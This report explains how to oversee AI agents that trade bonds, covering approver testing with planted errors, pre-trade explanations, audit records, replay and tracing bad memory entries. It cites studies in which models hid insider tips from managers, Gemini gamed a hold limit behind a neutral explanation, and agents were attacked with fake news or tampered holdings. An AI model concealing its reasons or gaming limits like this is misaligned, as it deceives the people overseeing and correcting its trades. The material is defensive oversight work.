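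Some bad bond orders look harmless unless the approver knows about earlier trades. For example, an agent might request approval to buy $5 million of a telecom company's bond from an approved dealer an hour after buying $5 million of another bond issued by the same company. If the request shows the total position in the company's bonds after the trade, the approver doesn't have to search the log for the earlier purchase.

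But a clearer display can make approvers overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies, each with 12 participants, in which people checked the work of an agent that uses a web browser. A new display helped participants find errors faster, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. In the first study, one participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart when the cart contained two. The approval screen for a bond order should therefore take the size, dealers and spread from the program that will send the order, not from the agent's description.

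Programming experience and feedback made a larger difference in a study of coding. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect, much as a bad order can satisfy every parameter. The participants fixed 28 of 71 defects (39%). Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a desk should choose approvers who know bonds well over those who are comfortable with the software.

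The catch rate rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after participants had seen the results of their earlier work. Some of that improvement may have come from practice. Any extra vigilance seems to fade quickly. When a hidden defect came immediately after the agent had visibly failed a task, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When there was one correct task in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. These samples are small, but they suggest that a warning will not keep an approver alert for long.

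Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they left a defect unresolved, so a desk will learn very little about its approvers' catch rate by asking how sure they are. Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time went into fixing the defect rather than looking for it.

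### Measuring the catch rate on a bond desk

A desk will have to test its approvers to know how well they catch bad trades. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns the oversight of AI agents at AI developers, proposes measuring how often people override deliberately flawed proposals. Other fields already run similar tests. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to process samples with known but undisclosed results. The paper found no comparable published test of the people who review AI agents' work at the developers.

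The bond desk could test approvers by mixing planted proposals with the real ones in the approval queue. The program that sends orders has to recognize the planted proposals and block them even if the trader approves them. This works well for approval before the RFQ. At the quote stage, a live test would require asking dealers to price a bond that nobody wants to buy, so the desk should use quotes recorded from past auctions.

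The planted errors should be ones that the automated checks let through. If a hard limit already stops a $50 million order, testing whether the trader also notices it reveals little about what the trader adds. For the telecom order, the desk might plant these:

- The agent proposes buying the bond because its spread has widened, but the company lost a major lawsuit that morning.
- The reference price looks current, but other telecom bonds have fallen sharply since the last trade that went into it.
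- A colleague has already bought the same bond for the same fund, and the purchase has not yet reached the system.
- The bond belongs to a subsidiary with a similar name and no guarantee from the parent company.

The desk should report the catch rate for each type of error separately, because an overall figure depends heavily on how difficult the errors are. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed between 8% and 75% of defects, depending on the task. The desk should also plant errors at different times of day and after different numbers of approvals, since Anthropic's testers got much worse as their sessions went on.

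Suppose an approver sees 400 real proposals and 20 planted ones in a month, and refuses 30 of the real ones and 16 of the planted ones. A more experienced colleague, who has plenty of time and doesn't know what the approver decided, then reviews all 30 refused real proposals and a random 60 of the 370 approved ones. The results in this table are invented.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
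| Catch rate on planted errors | 16 refused of 20 | 80% |
| Refusals that the colleague judged right | 12 of 30 | 40% |
| Bad proposals among the approvals | 3 in the sample of 60, so about 18 in all 370 | 5% |
| Estimated catch rate on real errors | 12 refused of about 30 | 40% |
| False rejections | 18 of about 370 good proposals | 5% |

The approver caught 80% of the planted errors but only about 40% of the real ones. The planted errors may have been too obvious, or the approver may have recognized them as tests. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that such tests plausibly overstate detection in ordinary work because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Reviewing a sample of real approvals is therefore worth an experienced trader's time.

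One month gives only a rough estimate. With 16 catches out of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate on similar errors could plausibly be from 58% to 92%, and 80 out of 100 would narrow that range to 71% to 87%. The estimate for real errors is even less certain because it depends on three bad approvals, and the true rate could be from 20% to 65%. A desk with few proposals would do better to combine several months or several approvers before drawing conclusions about anyone.

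The colleague should judge the refusals by what the approver could have known at the time, such as whether the price was poor, the data was old or the order exceeded what the fund needed. The bond's later price is a less reliable guide because market movements would usually hide the benefit of refusing. If spreads typically move by 3 basis points a day, they move by almost 7 in a week. A desk whose refusals saved it an average of 2 basis points would need more than 40 unrelated refusals to distinguish the saving from those weekly movements.

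The desk should also record when each error was found. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording the severity of each defect in AI-generated research and code, and whether it was found during review, before production or after production. For bonds, the equivalent stages are before the RFQ, before acceptance and after the trade. If the desk finds more and more errors after the trade, approval may be getting weaker, or the agent may be making more mistakes. The catch rate on planted errors helps to distinguish these two explanations, as long as the planted errors stay equally difficult to catch.

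Review time is the easiest measure to collect because the software can log it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the work gets more complicated. For example, a trader who spends 12 seconds on a $5 million telecom order and 12 seconds on a $200,000 order probably isn't reading either very closely. A falling refusal rate is harder to interpret because the agent may have improved.

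These measures can also change the behavior they measure. If the desk sets a minimum review time of 60 seconds, traders may leave the ticket open while they do something else. If their bonuses depend on catching planted errors, they may reject anything unusual, which would raise the rate of false rejections. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also warns that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that firms could use the data to evaluate employees' performance. It suggests responding to missed errors with a break, a rotation to other work or more training. A desk could also show traders each planted error right after they decide on it, since Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did better once they had seen their own mistakes.

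A separate training session, using old bond tickets with errors added, would measure whether traders can recognize bad orders when they are looking for them. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used a similar test, putting 36 errors into one research paper that an agent had written and giving reviewers an hour to find them. If traders find most of the errors in training but miss them in the live queue, they probably need fewer proposals or more time. If they miss them in both, the desk needs different approvers or better information on the screen.

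## Explanations given before the agent acts

LTX promises "built-in explainability" before its agents take any action. Vendors use terms like this for three different things: a list of the conditions an order met, a list of the data sources behind it, and a paragraph of reasons generated by the language model. An approver can check the conditions and sources against other records, but will find it much harder to check whether the stated reasons led to the order.

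### Three ways to explain the telecom order

Suppose the telecom instruction includes a condition that the spread is at least 10 basis points wider than yesterday, and the agent proposes a bond that a dealer is offering at 104. The table below uses invented data to show a condition trace, which records each condition and whether the order met it. The source column adds citations.

| Condition | Value | Met? | Source |
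|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom company | Telecom | Yes | Venue's issuer file |
| Rated BBB+ | BBB+ | Yes | One rating agency, Monday |
| 9 to 11 years left | 9.8 years | Yes | Bond's terms |
| Spread at least 100 | 104 | Yes | Dealer's axe, 9:40 today |
| At least 10 wider than yesterday | 11 wider | Yes | Axe at 104, against a closing reference price of 93 |

The model's rationale might read: "This bond's spread has widened by 11 basis points since yesterday, while similar telecom bonds have barely moved. No company news explains the change, so the offer looks cheap."

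The approver can tell from the trace whether the software interpreted the instruction correctly and whether any conditions are missing, such as a limit on the total position in the company's bonds. The citations show where each value came from and how old it is. Here they show that the 11-point change compares a dealer's offer with a pricing model's estimate, so perhaps nobody has traded the bond at either level.

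An agent can also accurately cite a source that is false. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes an experiment that fed agents fake financial news. About 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision, and 26.7% changed the trade.

The approver can check the rationale's two statements, about price and news, only if the software also lists the bonds it compared and the news search it ran. If the software searched for the issuer's name but newspapers reported a lost lawsuit under the parent company's name, the statement about news would accurately describe an incomplete search, and the bond would not be cheap. Even if both statements are true, the approver can't tell from them whether they are why the model chose this bond.

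A condition trace doesn't have this problem when fixed rules make the decision, because the same code evaluates the conditions and writes the trace. But if a model makes the final choice, the trace may show only that the choice was allowed. For example, if eight bonds meet all five conditions and the agent proposes one, the trace would look much the same for the other seven.

### LTX's "show your work"

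LTX developed its explanation method for a product that answered questions. In a demonstration reported by Fortune (2023), Kwiatkowski asked BondGPT for telecom bonds yielding between 5% and 8% and maturing after 2030, and got a list within seconds. BondGPT+, the version for firms, has a "Show Your Work" button. Kwiatkowski told A-Team Insight that the button lists every step behind an answer, including database lookups, bond calculations and rounding. For a question like the telecom one, those steps can explain the whole answer. A user could see, for example, whether the software calculated the yield to the final maturity or to an earlier date when the company may repay the bond.

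Broadridge's announcement of US patent 12,061,970 lists explanations given before the agent acts, along with agents that check each other and an AI compliance check. According to Verdict, the patented method uses a language model to coordinate the processing of a user's plain-language data query, which is a very different task from choosing a trade. The patent is also no evidence of the method's accuracy, since it shows only that an examiner found the method new enough to protect.

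LTX's trading agents also rank opportunities. In the *Trader TV* interview, LTX's staff cited the "show your work" button as a reason to trust the agents, but they didn't say whether it covers the ranking. If the button shows only a step called "rank eight bonds", the approver learns that the agent ranked the bonds but not why the telecom bond came first.

The LTX agents that check each other could catch some mistakes, such as a wrong bond identifier. In designs like this, one model typically produces an answer and another looks for errors in it. If the two models share data or an underlying model, they will miss many of the same errors, which is why Ren and colleagues recommend that an AI auditor use a different model family from the agent it audits. LTX's descriptions don't identify the models or include the share of errors the agents catch.

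The third part of the method, the compliance rules engine, checks BondGPT's responses against rules that each client can configure. In 2023, Kwiatkowski described it to Fortune as "another level of generative A.I." that reviews an answer before the user sees it. If it still works that way, it can make mistakes, so a desk shouldn't rely on it as a hard limit. A response can also comply with every rule and still give the wrong reason for a trade.

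### Testing the claim that hallucinations are prevented

A hallucination is a false statement that a model makes up. In A-Team Insight's *LTX Launches BondGPT Intelligence to Deepen AI Integration in Bond Trading Workflows*, Kwiatkowski said that "hallucinations are prevented" because BondGPT uses curated data and not GPT's generative capabilities. LTX's *Designing Trust* gives the same reason, that BondGPT retrieves information from verified sources instead of generating it.

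This vendor claim is partly plausible. If code copies a spread from a database into the answer, the model can't invent the number. But a model still has to interpret the question, and it can retrieve the correct spread for the wrong bond. Kwiatkowski also made the claim before LTX launched its trading agents. Unless LTX builds the agents' rationales from templates, a model generates them, and curated data can't guarantee that the model's conclusions are right. LTX's *BondGPT+* (2026) nevertheless repeats that curated sources "eliminate hallucinations".

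A client could test the claim with a few hundred questions and orders for which its own staff have worked out the correct answers. The test should include some traps:

- two subsidiaries with similar names
- a bond that two agencies rate differently
- a bond with no recent price
- an identifier that doesn't exist

The staff would then check every factual statement in the answers and rationales, counting invented numbers separately from real numbers attached to the wrong bond.

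The sample has to be large. If the staff find no errors in *n* statements, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 error-free statements, the rate could be 1%. At that rate, an agent that makes 100 proposals a day, each with five factual statements, would make five errors a day. After 3,000 error-free statements, the upper limit falls to 0.1%, or one error every two days.

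### When the stated reason isn't the real one

A rationale can contain only true statements and still leave out the reason that mattered. In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as an investment manager in a simulated stock market. They pressured it to perform and gave it an insider tip. According to Ren and colleagues' survey, GPT-4 traded on the tip in most runs and usually hid the reason from its manager. The strongest instruction against illegal trading reduced the rate of insider trading to almost zero.

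GPT-4 is now several generations old. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested two newer models with downloadable weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, in a similar scenario. Both had stronger preferences for concealing the tip when the manager didn't already know about it, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. For Gemma it was 59 points with one wording and 8 with the other, and for Qwen it was 25 and 1. Larger commercial models may behave differently.

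Shkolnikov argues that such results don't show that a model has a deceptive goal of its own, because the prompt supplies the role and the motive. Explicitly telling the models to present the trade as the result of public analysis increased concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving them only a motive. A bond desk should therefore read the agent's whole prompt, including the vendor's part, since instructions about how to present a trade can affect what the rationale leaves out.

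The timing of the explanation matters too. A language model writes text piece by piece, and what it has already written influences what comes next. If it names a bond before giving its reasons, it may produce reasons to fit the choice. Shkolnikov demonstrated this with a game in which models had to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". They had not settled on an option at that point, and their later answers were spread across all ten. Once a model had named an option, it stuck with it about 99% of the time, and its explanations fitted that option.

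An agent can therefore explain itself "before any action", as LTX promises, and still write the explanation after choosing the bond. If the developer has the agent write its reasons before it chooses, those reasons can influence the choice, though they won't necessarily do so.

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a more direct mismatch between a model's visible explanation and its internal reasoning. It occurred in a test version of Alpha Arena, a contest in which the company gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade crypto futures in October 2025. The test used a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The software let the model hold its position no more than three times in a row and required one visible line of reasoning. The model's longer internal reasoning included a complaint that it couldn't hold a fourth time. It then issued a new trading plan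 with a neutral explanation in the visible line, and went back to holding.

A bond agent limited to two RFQs a day might similarly cancel its order and create a new one to reset the count, then describe this as a routine update. The code should count RFQs across the trader's whole instruction, so that a new order doesn't reset the total.

Nof1 found the mismatch because it could read the internal reasoning, but such reasoning may become less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

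In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can identify what drives their answers to financial questions. Four small open models estimated the chances that companies would go bankrupt, borrowers would repay loans and financial staff would lose their licenses. The researchers asked each model whether each input would have a positive, negative or neutral effect on its answer. They then measured the input's actual effect with SHAP, a method that varies the inputs and divides the resulting changes in the answer among them.

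The effects the models stated matched the measured effects for an average of 25% to 57% of inputs, depending on the model and prompt, while guessing would give 33%. The models may have relied on what names such as "cash" and "profit" suggested instead of how they used the numbers. They were also weak at the tasks, and they answered questions about inputs in general, not about one decision. A current trading agent could do much better, so a desk should measure how often its own agent's stated effects match the measured ones.

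For the telecom order, the desk could block the agent from sending anything to the market and run it repeatedly on stored data, changing one input at a time. These results are invented.

| Inputs | Times the agent proposed the bond, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 |
| Similar telecom bonds have also widened by 11 | 6 |
| An article about a lost lawsuit is added | 17 |
| The offer comes from a different dealer | 9 |

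The comparison with similar bonds clearly mattered, as the agent stated in its rationale. But the agent proposed the bond almost as often after bad news, so the absence of news was probably not a real reason. The dealer's name had a large effect that the agent didn't mention. The desk would want to know why before letting the agent choose whom to trade with.

### What a rationale can still reveal

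A rationale can expose a mistake even if it doesn't give the model's real reasons. If it describes the telecom bond as maturing in six years, or names a subsidiary the trader has never heard of, the approver can refuse the order immediately. In the DeepSeek case from *ReguSim*, the explanation mentioned the price rise that made the order illegal.

Rationales can also reveal misread data. Nof1 found that several models read a series of prices backward, even with notes explaining the order. A bond agent that made this mistake might write that the spread had tightened from 104 to 93 when it had widened from 93 to 104. A trader who knew the bond would probably notice the error in the rationale, but a ticket showing only the final spread would look normal.

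One of Nof1's published trades shows how closely a reviewer has to read. Claude bought bitcoin and wrote that the price was "well above" its recent average and recovering from "oversold" levels. The price was only 0.2% above the average. Traders usually call a market oversold when its momentum index is below 30, but the index had fallen no lower than 35.8 in the data Claude received. Claude quoted the figures correctly but exaggerated them in its descriptions. The trade reached its profit target the next day, so a desk that reviewed only losing trades would have missed this.

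An agent's stated confidence is less useful. In Nof1's runs, Qwen 3 routinely reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, but their scores had no apparent connection to how well they traded. A desk should leave confidence scores off the approval screen unless its own records show that they predict good trades.

The wording of a model's reasoning may still help software decide which orders need a closer look. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) examined one model's reasoning in a simulated market and found that words such as "secure" and "guarantee" were more typical when the model accepted the other side's price to trade at once than when it kept improving its own quote in small steps. According to the paper, this difference doesn't show what caused the decision. But a desk could send a bond order to a second reviewer if similar language appeared when there was no reason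 to hurry.

### Whether explanations help the approver

Showing more facts on the screen helped the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, but neither that experiment nor Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study isolated the effect of a persuasive rationale. On a bond desk, such a rationale might help a trader notice a weak argument, or it might give a busy trader a reason to stop checking.

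Until a desk has tested this, it makes sense to show the conditions and sources first, and the rationale only after the trader has entered their own estimate of the fair spread. The trader should read the rationale before the RFQ goes out, because reading 80 words takes about 20 seconds, most of the time a 30-second quote is open.

The desk can use the planted errors that test an approver's catch rate to test whether a rationale helps approvers catch errors. It would show a randomly chosen half of the planted errors with a rationale and the other half without, keeping the conditions and sources the same. The agent should write the rationales for the bad orders, because a person might write less convincing ones. The desk should also compare how often traders refuse good orders with and without a rationale, since a rationale could make them more suspicious of all orders.

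To reliably detect an increase in the catch rate from 60% to 75%, the desk would need about 150 planted errors with a rationale and 150 without. This would take three months with five approvers, each given 20 planted errors a month.

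## Audit trails and the reconstruction of a decision

Someone may have to explain a trade afterward without relying on the agent. Suppose the telecom bond loses value and the fund's auditor asks why the desk bought it. The auditor should be able to tell from the records alone what the agent knew, why it acted, who allowed the trade and what the desk actually bought. Ren and colleagues propose nearly the same test in their November 2026 survey of trading agents. A desk can try it on any past order by giving the records to a colleague who had no part in the trade.

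### What an order log leaves out

An ordinary order log would show that the desk bought $5 million of the telecom bond on Friday at 10:10 at a spread of 104 basis points. It would also show the dealer and the login used. To find out why the desk bought that bond, an auditor could ask the person who chose it or, if the choice followed fixed rules, read the rules and apply them to the same figures.

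If an auditor asks a model that judges each opportunity why it bought a bond, the model writes a new answer from whatever text it receives now, which may not include what it read before the trade. The trader's instruction doesn't fully explain the choice either, because several bonds may have met its conditions. Ren and colleagues also point out that agents keep notes that shape later orders, and that the companies hosting the models can update them without notice, so the model that answers the auditor may not be the one that traded.

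Existing rules on order records help a little. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that the State of Nebraska reproduces requires a US broker to mark any order it enters at its own discretion. An auditor can see from the mark that the broker made a choice, but not what the choice depended on.

### Ten signals and how far to trust them

Ren and colleagues checked which of ten kinds of information, or "signals", each study of trading agents had recorded. The table lists the signals from most to least often recorded and applies them to the telecom order. A reviewer needs five of the ten to reconstruct a decision.

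| Signal | What it would tell the auditor | One of the five? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | Why the agent claimed to be buying | Yes |
| Time-stamped inputs | Which prices and news it had, and when they arrived | Yes |
| Model version and configuration | Which model and prompt were running | Yes |
| Messages between agents | Whether another agent supplied the idea | No |
| Evaluation over time | How the agent's earlier purchases turned out | No |
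| State and memory | Which notes and positions it relied on | No |
| Order linked to intent | Which instruction and checks led to this order | Yes |
| Human intervention | Who approved or changed it | Yes |
| External records | What the dealer and the venue recorded | No |
| Identical-input replay | Whether the agent would decide the same way again | No |

No study recorded all five items, and the closest recorded three. Nof1's crypto contest kept the inputs, the reasoning and the link from each order to its reasoning, but no human approvals. The design by Gong and colleagues kept that link, the approvals and the policy version, but not the reasoning. One person coded the studies, often from summaries, so some codes are probably wrong. The studies also describe research systems, and commercial products may record more. Researchers often omit even simpler details. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You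 and colleagues, 2026) found that they reported how orders turned into trades for only 47 of 80 trading systems.

Ren and colleagues also rank evidence the way an auditor would, from weakest to strongest:

1. The agent's own account, including its stated confidence.
2. Internal records, such as logs of orders, tool calls and memory.
3. Re-performance, which means running the decision again or testing it with changed inputs.
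4. Inspection of the model's internal workings.
5. Confirmation from outside, such as a broker's or an exchange's records.

The agent's account ranks last because experiments have shown that a model's explanation can hide or misstate the reasons for its decision. The ranking is based on independence, however, and the most independent evidence is often useful only for the easiest question, which is what the desk traded. A dealer's confirmation proves that the desk bought $5 million of bonds at 104, but it doesn't show why. To establish the reasons, the auditor has to combine weaker evidence, and a desk that uses a hosted model usually can't inspect the model's internal workings.

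### A decision record for the telecom order

Ren and colleagues sketch a complete record for a hypothetical purchase of Nvidia shares. The record of a bond trade needs extra fields, because no public order book shows what other prices were available at the time. The values below are invented.

| Field | Telecom order | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Version 3, which the trader wrote on Friday at 8:50 and which expires at 4 p.m. | Internal |
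| Inputs | Dealer A's axe at 104, received at 9:40; yesterday's close of 93; one news search, no results | Internal copy |
| Reference price | 103 at 9:41; newest trade in the bond on Tuesday | Outside supplier |
| Memory | Note 12, from Monday: "The company is reducing its debt" | Internal |
| Model | Versions of the model, prompt and tools, with settings | Internal, partly the vendor's word |
| Rationale | "The spread has widened by 11 while similar bonds have barely moved" | Agent's own account |
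| Intent and checks | Buy up to $5 million from four dealers at 102 or wider; every limit passed | Internal, repeatable |
| Approval | The trader approved the RFQ and that range at 9:52, with a copy of the screen | Internal |
| Dealers asked | A, B, C and D at 10:00 | Venue |
| Quotes | A 104, B 102, C 101, D no answer | Venue |
| Fill | $5 million from A at 104, at 10:10 | Dealer's confirmation |
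| Public trade report | $5 million at a yield of 5.24% | TRACE |
| Replay | The agent proposed the same bond in 18 of 20 runs | Re-performance |

The losing quotes let the auditor judge the price. The second-best offer was two basis points tighter, so asking several dealers saved at least $7,500 compared with buying from B. If the desk kept only the winning quote, the auditor could not tell this trade from one in which A was the only dealer to answer. The record should also include refusals and expired quotes, since D's silence may affect whom the agent asks next time.

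The desk has to save the reference price as it stood when the decision was made. A supplier may later revise its estimate, and an auditor who looked up Friday's price a month later might see one that already included Friday's trade. The record should also show the age of the newest trade next to the price, as the approval screen does.

The public report is the best check on the price, but the auditor has to convert that price into a spread. If the comparable Treasury yielded 4.20% at 10:10, a bond yield of 5.24% gives a spread of 104 basis points. If the auditor used the Treasury's closing yield of 4.25% by mistake, the spread would be 99 basis points, and the purchase would seem to have broken the trader's floor of 100. The record must therefore include the Treasury yield at the time of the trade.

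The venue's records are independent of the agent only if different companies run them. LTX supplies both, so its list of quotes is strong evidence about the dealers but weaker evidence about its own agent. The dealer's confirmation and the TRACE report come from outside LTX. LTX promises a full record, and a client could ask whether that includes the agent's notes, the model version and every losing quote.

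The copy of the approval screen shows what the trader saw, which an entry recording only that the trader approved at 9:52 would leave out. In the Citigroup case, the missing price feed mattered as much as the trader's click.

Gong and colleagues also keep the control software's reasons separate from the model's. For each approval or refusal, the software stores a code for the rule that decided it. In their 48 synthetic cases, this design filled all 13 evidence fields. An agent with its rules in the prompt filled seven, and one with no independent checks filled five. Gong and colleagues chose the fields themselves, so the comparison mostly shows that such a record is feasible.

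### Running the decision again

Replay means giving the agent the same stored inputs and comparing the new decision with the old one. Ren and colleagues report that frontier models were 50% to 96% repeatable, but they took that range from an earlier version of *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), and the current version no longer contains it. *Replayable Financial Agents* now analyzes 2,957 runs on two synthetic tasks, sorting alerts about suspicious transactions and handling errors in financial data. Neither task involves trading. Khatchadourian dropped a third task, about portfolios, because its totals and labels were inconsistent.

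The four hosted models in the current version, all from 2025, handled each case three times. Depending on the model and the task, they made the same decision every time on 64% to 94% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order on only 20% to 70%. The decision figures are uncertain because the software filled in a default answer when it couldn't read the model's answer, and didn't record when it did this.

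These percentages also depend on the number of runs. An agent that picks one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has a 73% chance of giving the same answer in all three of three runs, but only a 43% chance of doing so in all eight of eight runs. A vendor that advertises high repeatability should therefore state how many times it ran each case.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested two newer models on the same kinds of task in July 2026, again with three runs per case. The table shows the share of runs that matched the most common result for their case.

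| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, inputs to them and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs per case, these rates mean that the decision changed on at most about 15% of cases for Terra and 17% for Sonnet. But even when all three decisions agreed, the runs took different paths about two-thirds of the time. Some paths differed only in wording, but in others the model saw different evidence. In one case, Sonnet used slightly different terms across runs to search for earlier fixes. It found nothing in one run and an entry summarizing 50 similar cases in the other two, but made the same decision each time. A bond agent could search for news under the issuer's name in one run and the parent company's in the next, and propose the same bond even if only one of the searches found a lawsuit.

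An auditor can conclude very little from a single replay. If the agent proposes the telecom bond in 90% of runs, one replay in ten will produce a different proposal even though nothing has changed. Twenty runs give a usable estimate of how often the agent proposes the bond, and they cost little compared with a $5 million purchase.

Replay of a bond trade is also limited by the stored quotes. The auditor can give the agent the quotes from Friday's auction, but has none to give if the agent asks a dealer it did not ask then. The desk needs a rule for these runs, such as ending them and counting them separately. The auditor also has to restore the agent's notes as they stood at 9:40 on Friday. The vendor may have withdrawn the model by the time of an audit, so a desk might replay a sample of trades every week while the same version is still available.

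The approval checks are much easier to repeat because they are ordinary code. An independent program reproduced all 48 authorization decisions in Gong and colleagues' prototype. So an auditor can establish exactly why the software allowed the telecom order, but can only estimate how likely the model was to propose it.

Runs can also agree when the agent repeats a mistake or when their records are all incomplete in the same way. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, a small model called Granite chose to investigate a $20 discrepancy in all three runs, although its rules required it to escalate anything of $10 or more. Khatchadourian also deleted tool calls from the records of 48 runs, and the records still agreed perfectly. A check for required tools detected the deletions in only half of them. The program that ran the tools had separately recorded each call as it finished, and comparing the two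 sets of records revealed every deletion. For the telecom order, the venue's list of RFQs could serve as the second record and would reveal any RFQ missing from the agent's log.

### Tracing a bad input through an agent's memory

An agent's notes and its list of holdings can carry an error from one day's trades into the next. Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *TradeTrap* with agents that each started with $5,000 and traded a technology-heavy set of about 100 large US stocks over a month of historical prices. In one test, the researchers changed what the agents read about their own positions, while a separate log kept the true trades.

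One agent, which followed fixed stages of analysis and trading, read tampered data showing that it still held a stock it had sold. It kept selling and built up a large short position, a bet that the price would fall. The market rose, and the agent lost 61%. At the worst point, its portfolio was 92% below its peak. Without the tampering, the same agent gained 0.9%.

A second agent, which chose its own tools at each step, read that it held none of the stock and kept buying more. Its return rose from 7.8% to 9.8% because it had bought heavily into a stock that happened to go up. A desk that investigated only losing trades would have missed this fault. The same could happen with the telecom bond if the agent's list of holdings failed to update after Friday's purchase. The agent would see no position in the bond and could buy another $5 million on Monday.

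In another test, Yan and colleagues inserted false trades with realistic times and prices into the agents' stored history, where they remained from one session to the next. The more flexible agent's return fell from 7.8% to 1.9%, without a sudden collapse that would alert a trading desk.

Yan and colleagues deliberately attacked agents in simulated share trading, so their results don't show how often an agent's records go wrong by accident. When they changed only what the agents read about their positions, the separate log of actual trades stayed correct, so comparing the two would have exposed the error. When they put false trades into the stored history itself, a desk could have caught them only by comparing that history with an outside record, such as a broker's. According to Ren and colleagues, no study has tested that comparison with planted errors. A bond desk can make the comparison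 every evening using the dealers' confirmations, and again once the trades settle.

An agent's false beliefs are harder to find than errors in its record of positions, because no dealer or custodian has a correct copy to check them against. Suppose that on Monday a news feed wrongly reports that the telecom company will use the sale of its phone masts to repay debt. The agent stores this as note 12, which is one of the inputs it reads before Friday's purchase. A week later, a rating agency downgrades the company because of its debt. The spread widens by 20 basis points and the position loses $75,000.

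The auditor starts with the Friday order and works backward. The decision record links the order to note 12 and links the note to Monday's news item, which the company never confirmed. The auditor then searches forward for everything else that used the note.

| Day | What the agent did | Read note 12? | Result of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | Sent an RFQ for the company's five-year bond, without trading | Yes | Affected, and the dealers learned of the order |
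| Thursday | Bought $2 million of a bank's bond | No | Not affected |
| Friday | Bought $5 million of the telecom bond | Yes | Affected |
| Next Monday | Proposed $3 million more, which the trader refused | Yes | Affected, at no cost |

A search of completed trades would find only the Friday purchase, so the desk also has to keep records of unsuccessful RFQs and refused proposals. The search must also include any notes the agent wrote after reading note 12, such as "Prefer telecom companies that are paying off debt", because the agent may have based later orders on those notes without rereading note 12.

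A link in the log shows that the agent read the note before it acted, but not that the note changed its decision. The desk can test that by replaying the decision with and without the note. If the agent proposed the telecom bond in 18 of 20 runs with the note and 7 of 20 without it, the note probably mattered. The desk should then remove the note from what the agent reads and keep a copy for the auditor. It should also check that the agent has stopped repeating the note's claim, because one of the crypto agents kept following a strategy after its user had deleted it.

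Nobody has measured how well reviewers can trace a trading agent's error to the orders it affected. Ren and colleagues suggest planting errors and counting how many affected orders a review finds and how many unaffected ones it wrongly flags. The results they cite from outside finance are discouraging. On a benchmark of failed tasks by teams of agents, the best automated method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2% of the time. A bond desk with one agent and a few orders a day has an easier job, provided the links between its records exist.

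### Checking a written account against the log

Few managers or clients will read a decision record, so they will need a summary, which another language model may well write. Ren and colleagues propose that every statement in such a summary cite the records it relies on. Here is how an auditor might check an invented summary of the telecom purchase.

| Statement | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The desk bought $5 million at 104." | Dealer's confirmation | Correct |
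| "This was the best of four quotes." | Venue's list of quotes | Wrong: three dealers answered |
| "The trader approved the purchase." | Approval | Incomplete: the trader approved the RFQ and a range of spreads |
| "There was no news about the company." | News search | Unsupported: one search found nothing |
| "The bond looked cheap compared with similar ones." | Rationale and replays | Plausible: with similar bonds also wider, the agent proposed it in only 6 of 20 runs |

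Code can check the first two statements by comparing numbers, but the others need a reader who understands what the record can prove. A statement can cite a real record that doesn't support it, as the fourth does with the news search. The auditor should also look for retractions or corrections that arrived after the trade, and keep them separate from what the agent could have known on Friday.

Even if all five statements were correct, the account would be misleading because it leaves out note 12. The auditor can find such omissions only by going through everything the agent read and did and asking whether the account should mention each item.

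A language model could do much of this work. Ren and colleagues recommend giving it read-only access to the records and having a person check its findings against the records it cites, though this design is still a proposal. The survey also gives a reason for caution. In *ReguSim*, models that monitored simulated traders relied partly on names that revealed the traders' roles. When the researchers removed the names, the models' detection scores fell by 8 to 18 points, and a simple trained classifier outperformed them.

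### Keeping the records and preventing changes

If the agent can edit its own log, the log is no more reliable than the agent's own rationale. The agent should be able to add to its notes, but a separate program should save every version where neither the agent nor the trader can change it. The desk can also store a digital fingerprint of each day's records with an outside party. This would reveal any later change to the records, but not that Monday's news item was false when it arrived.

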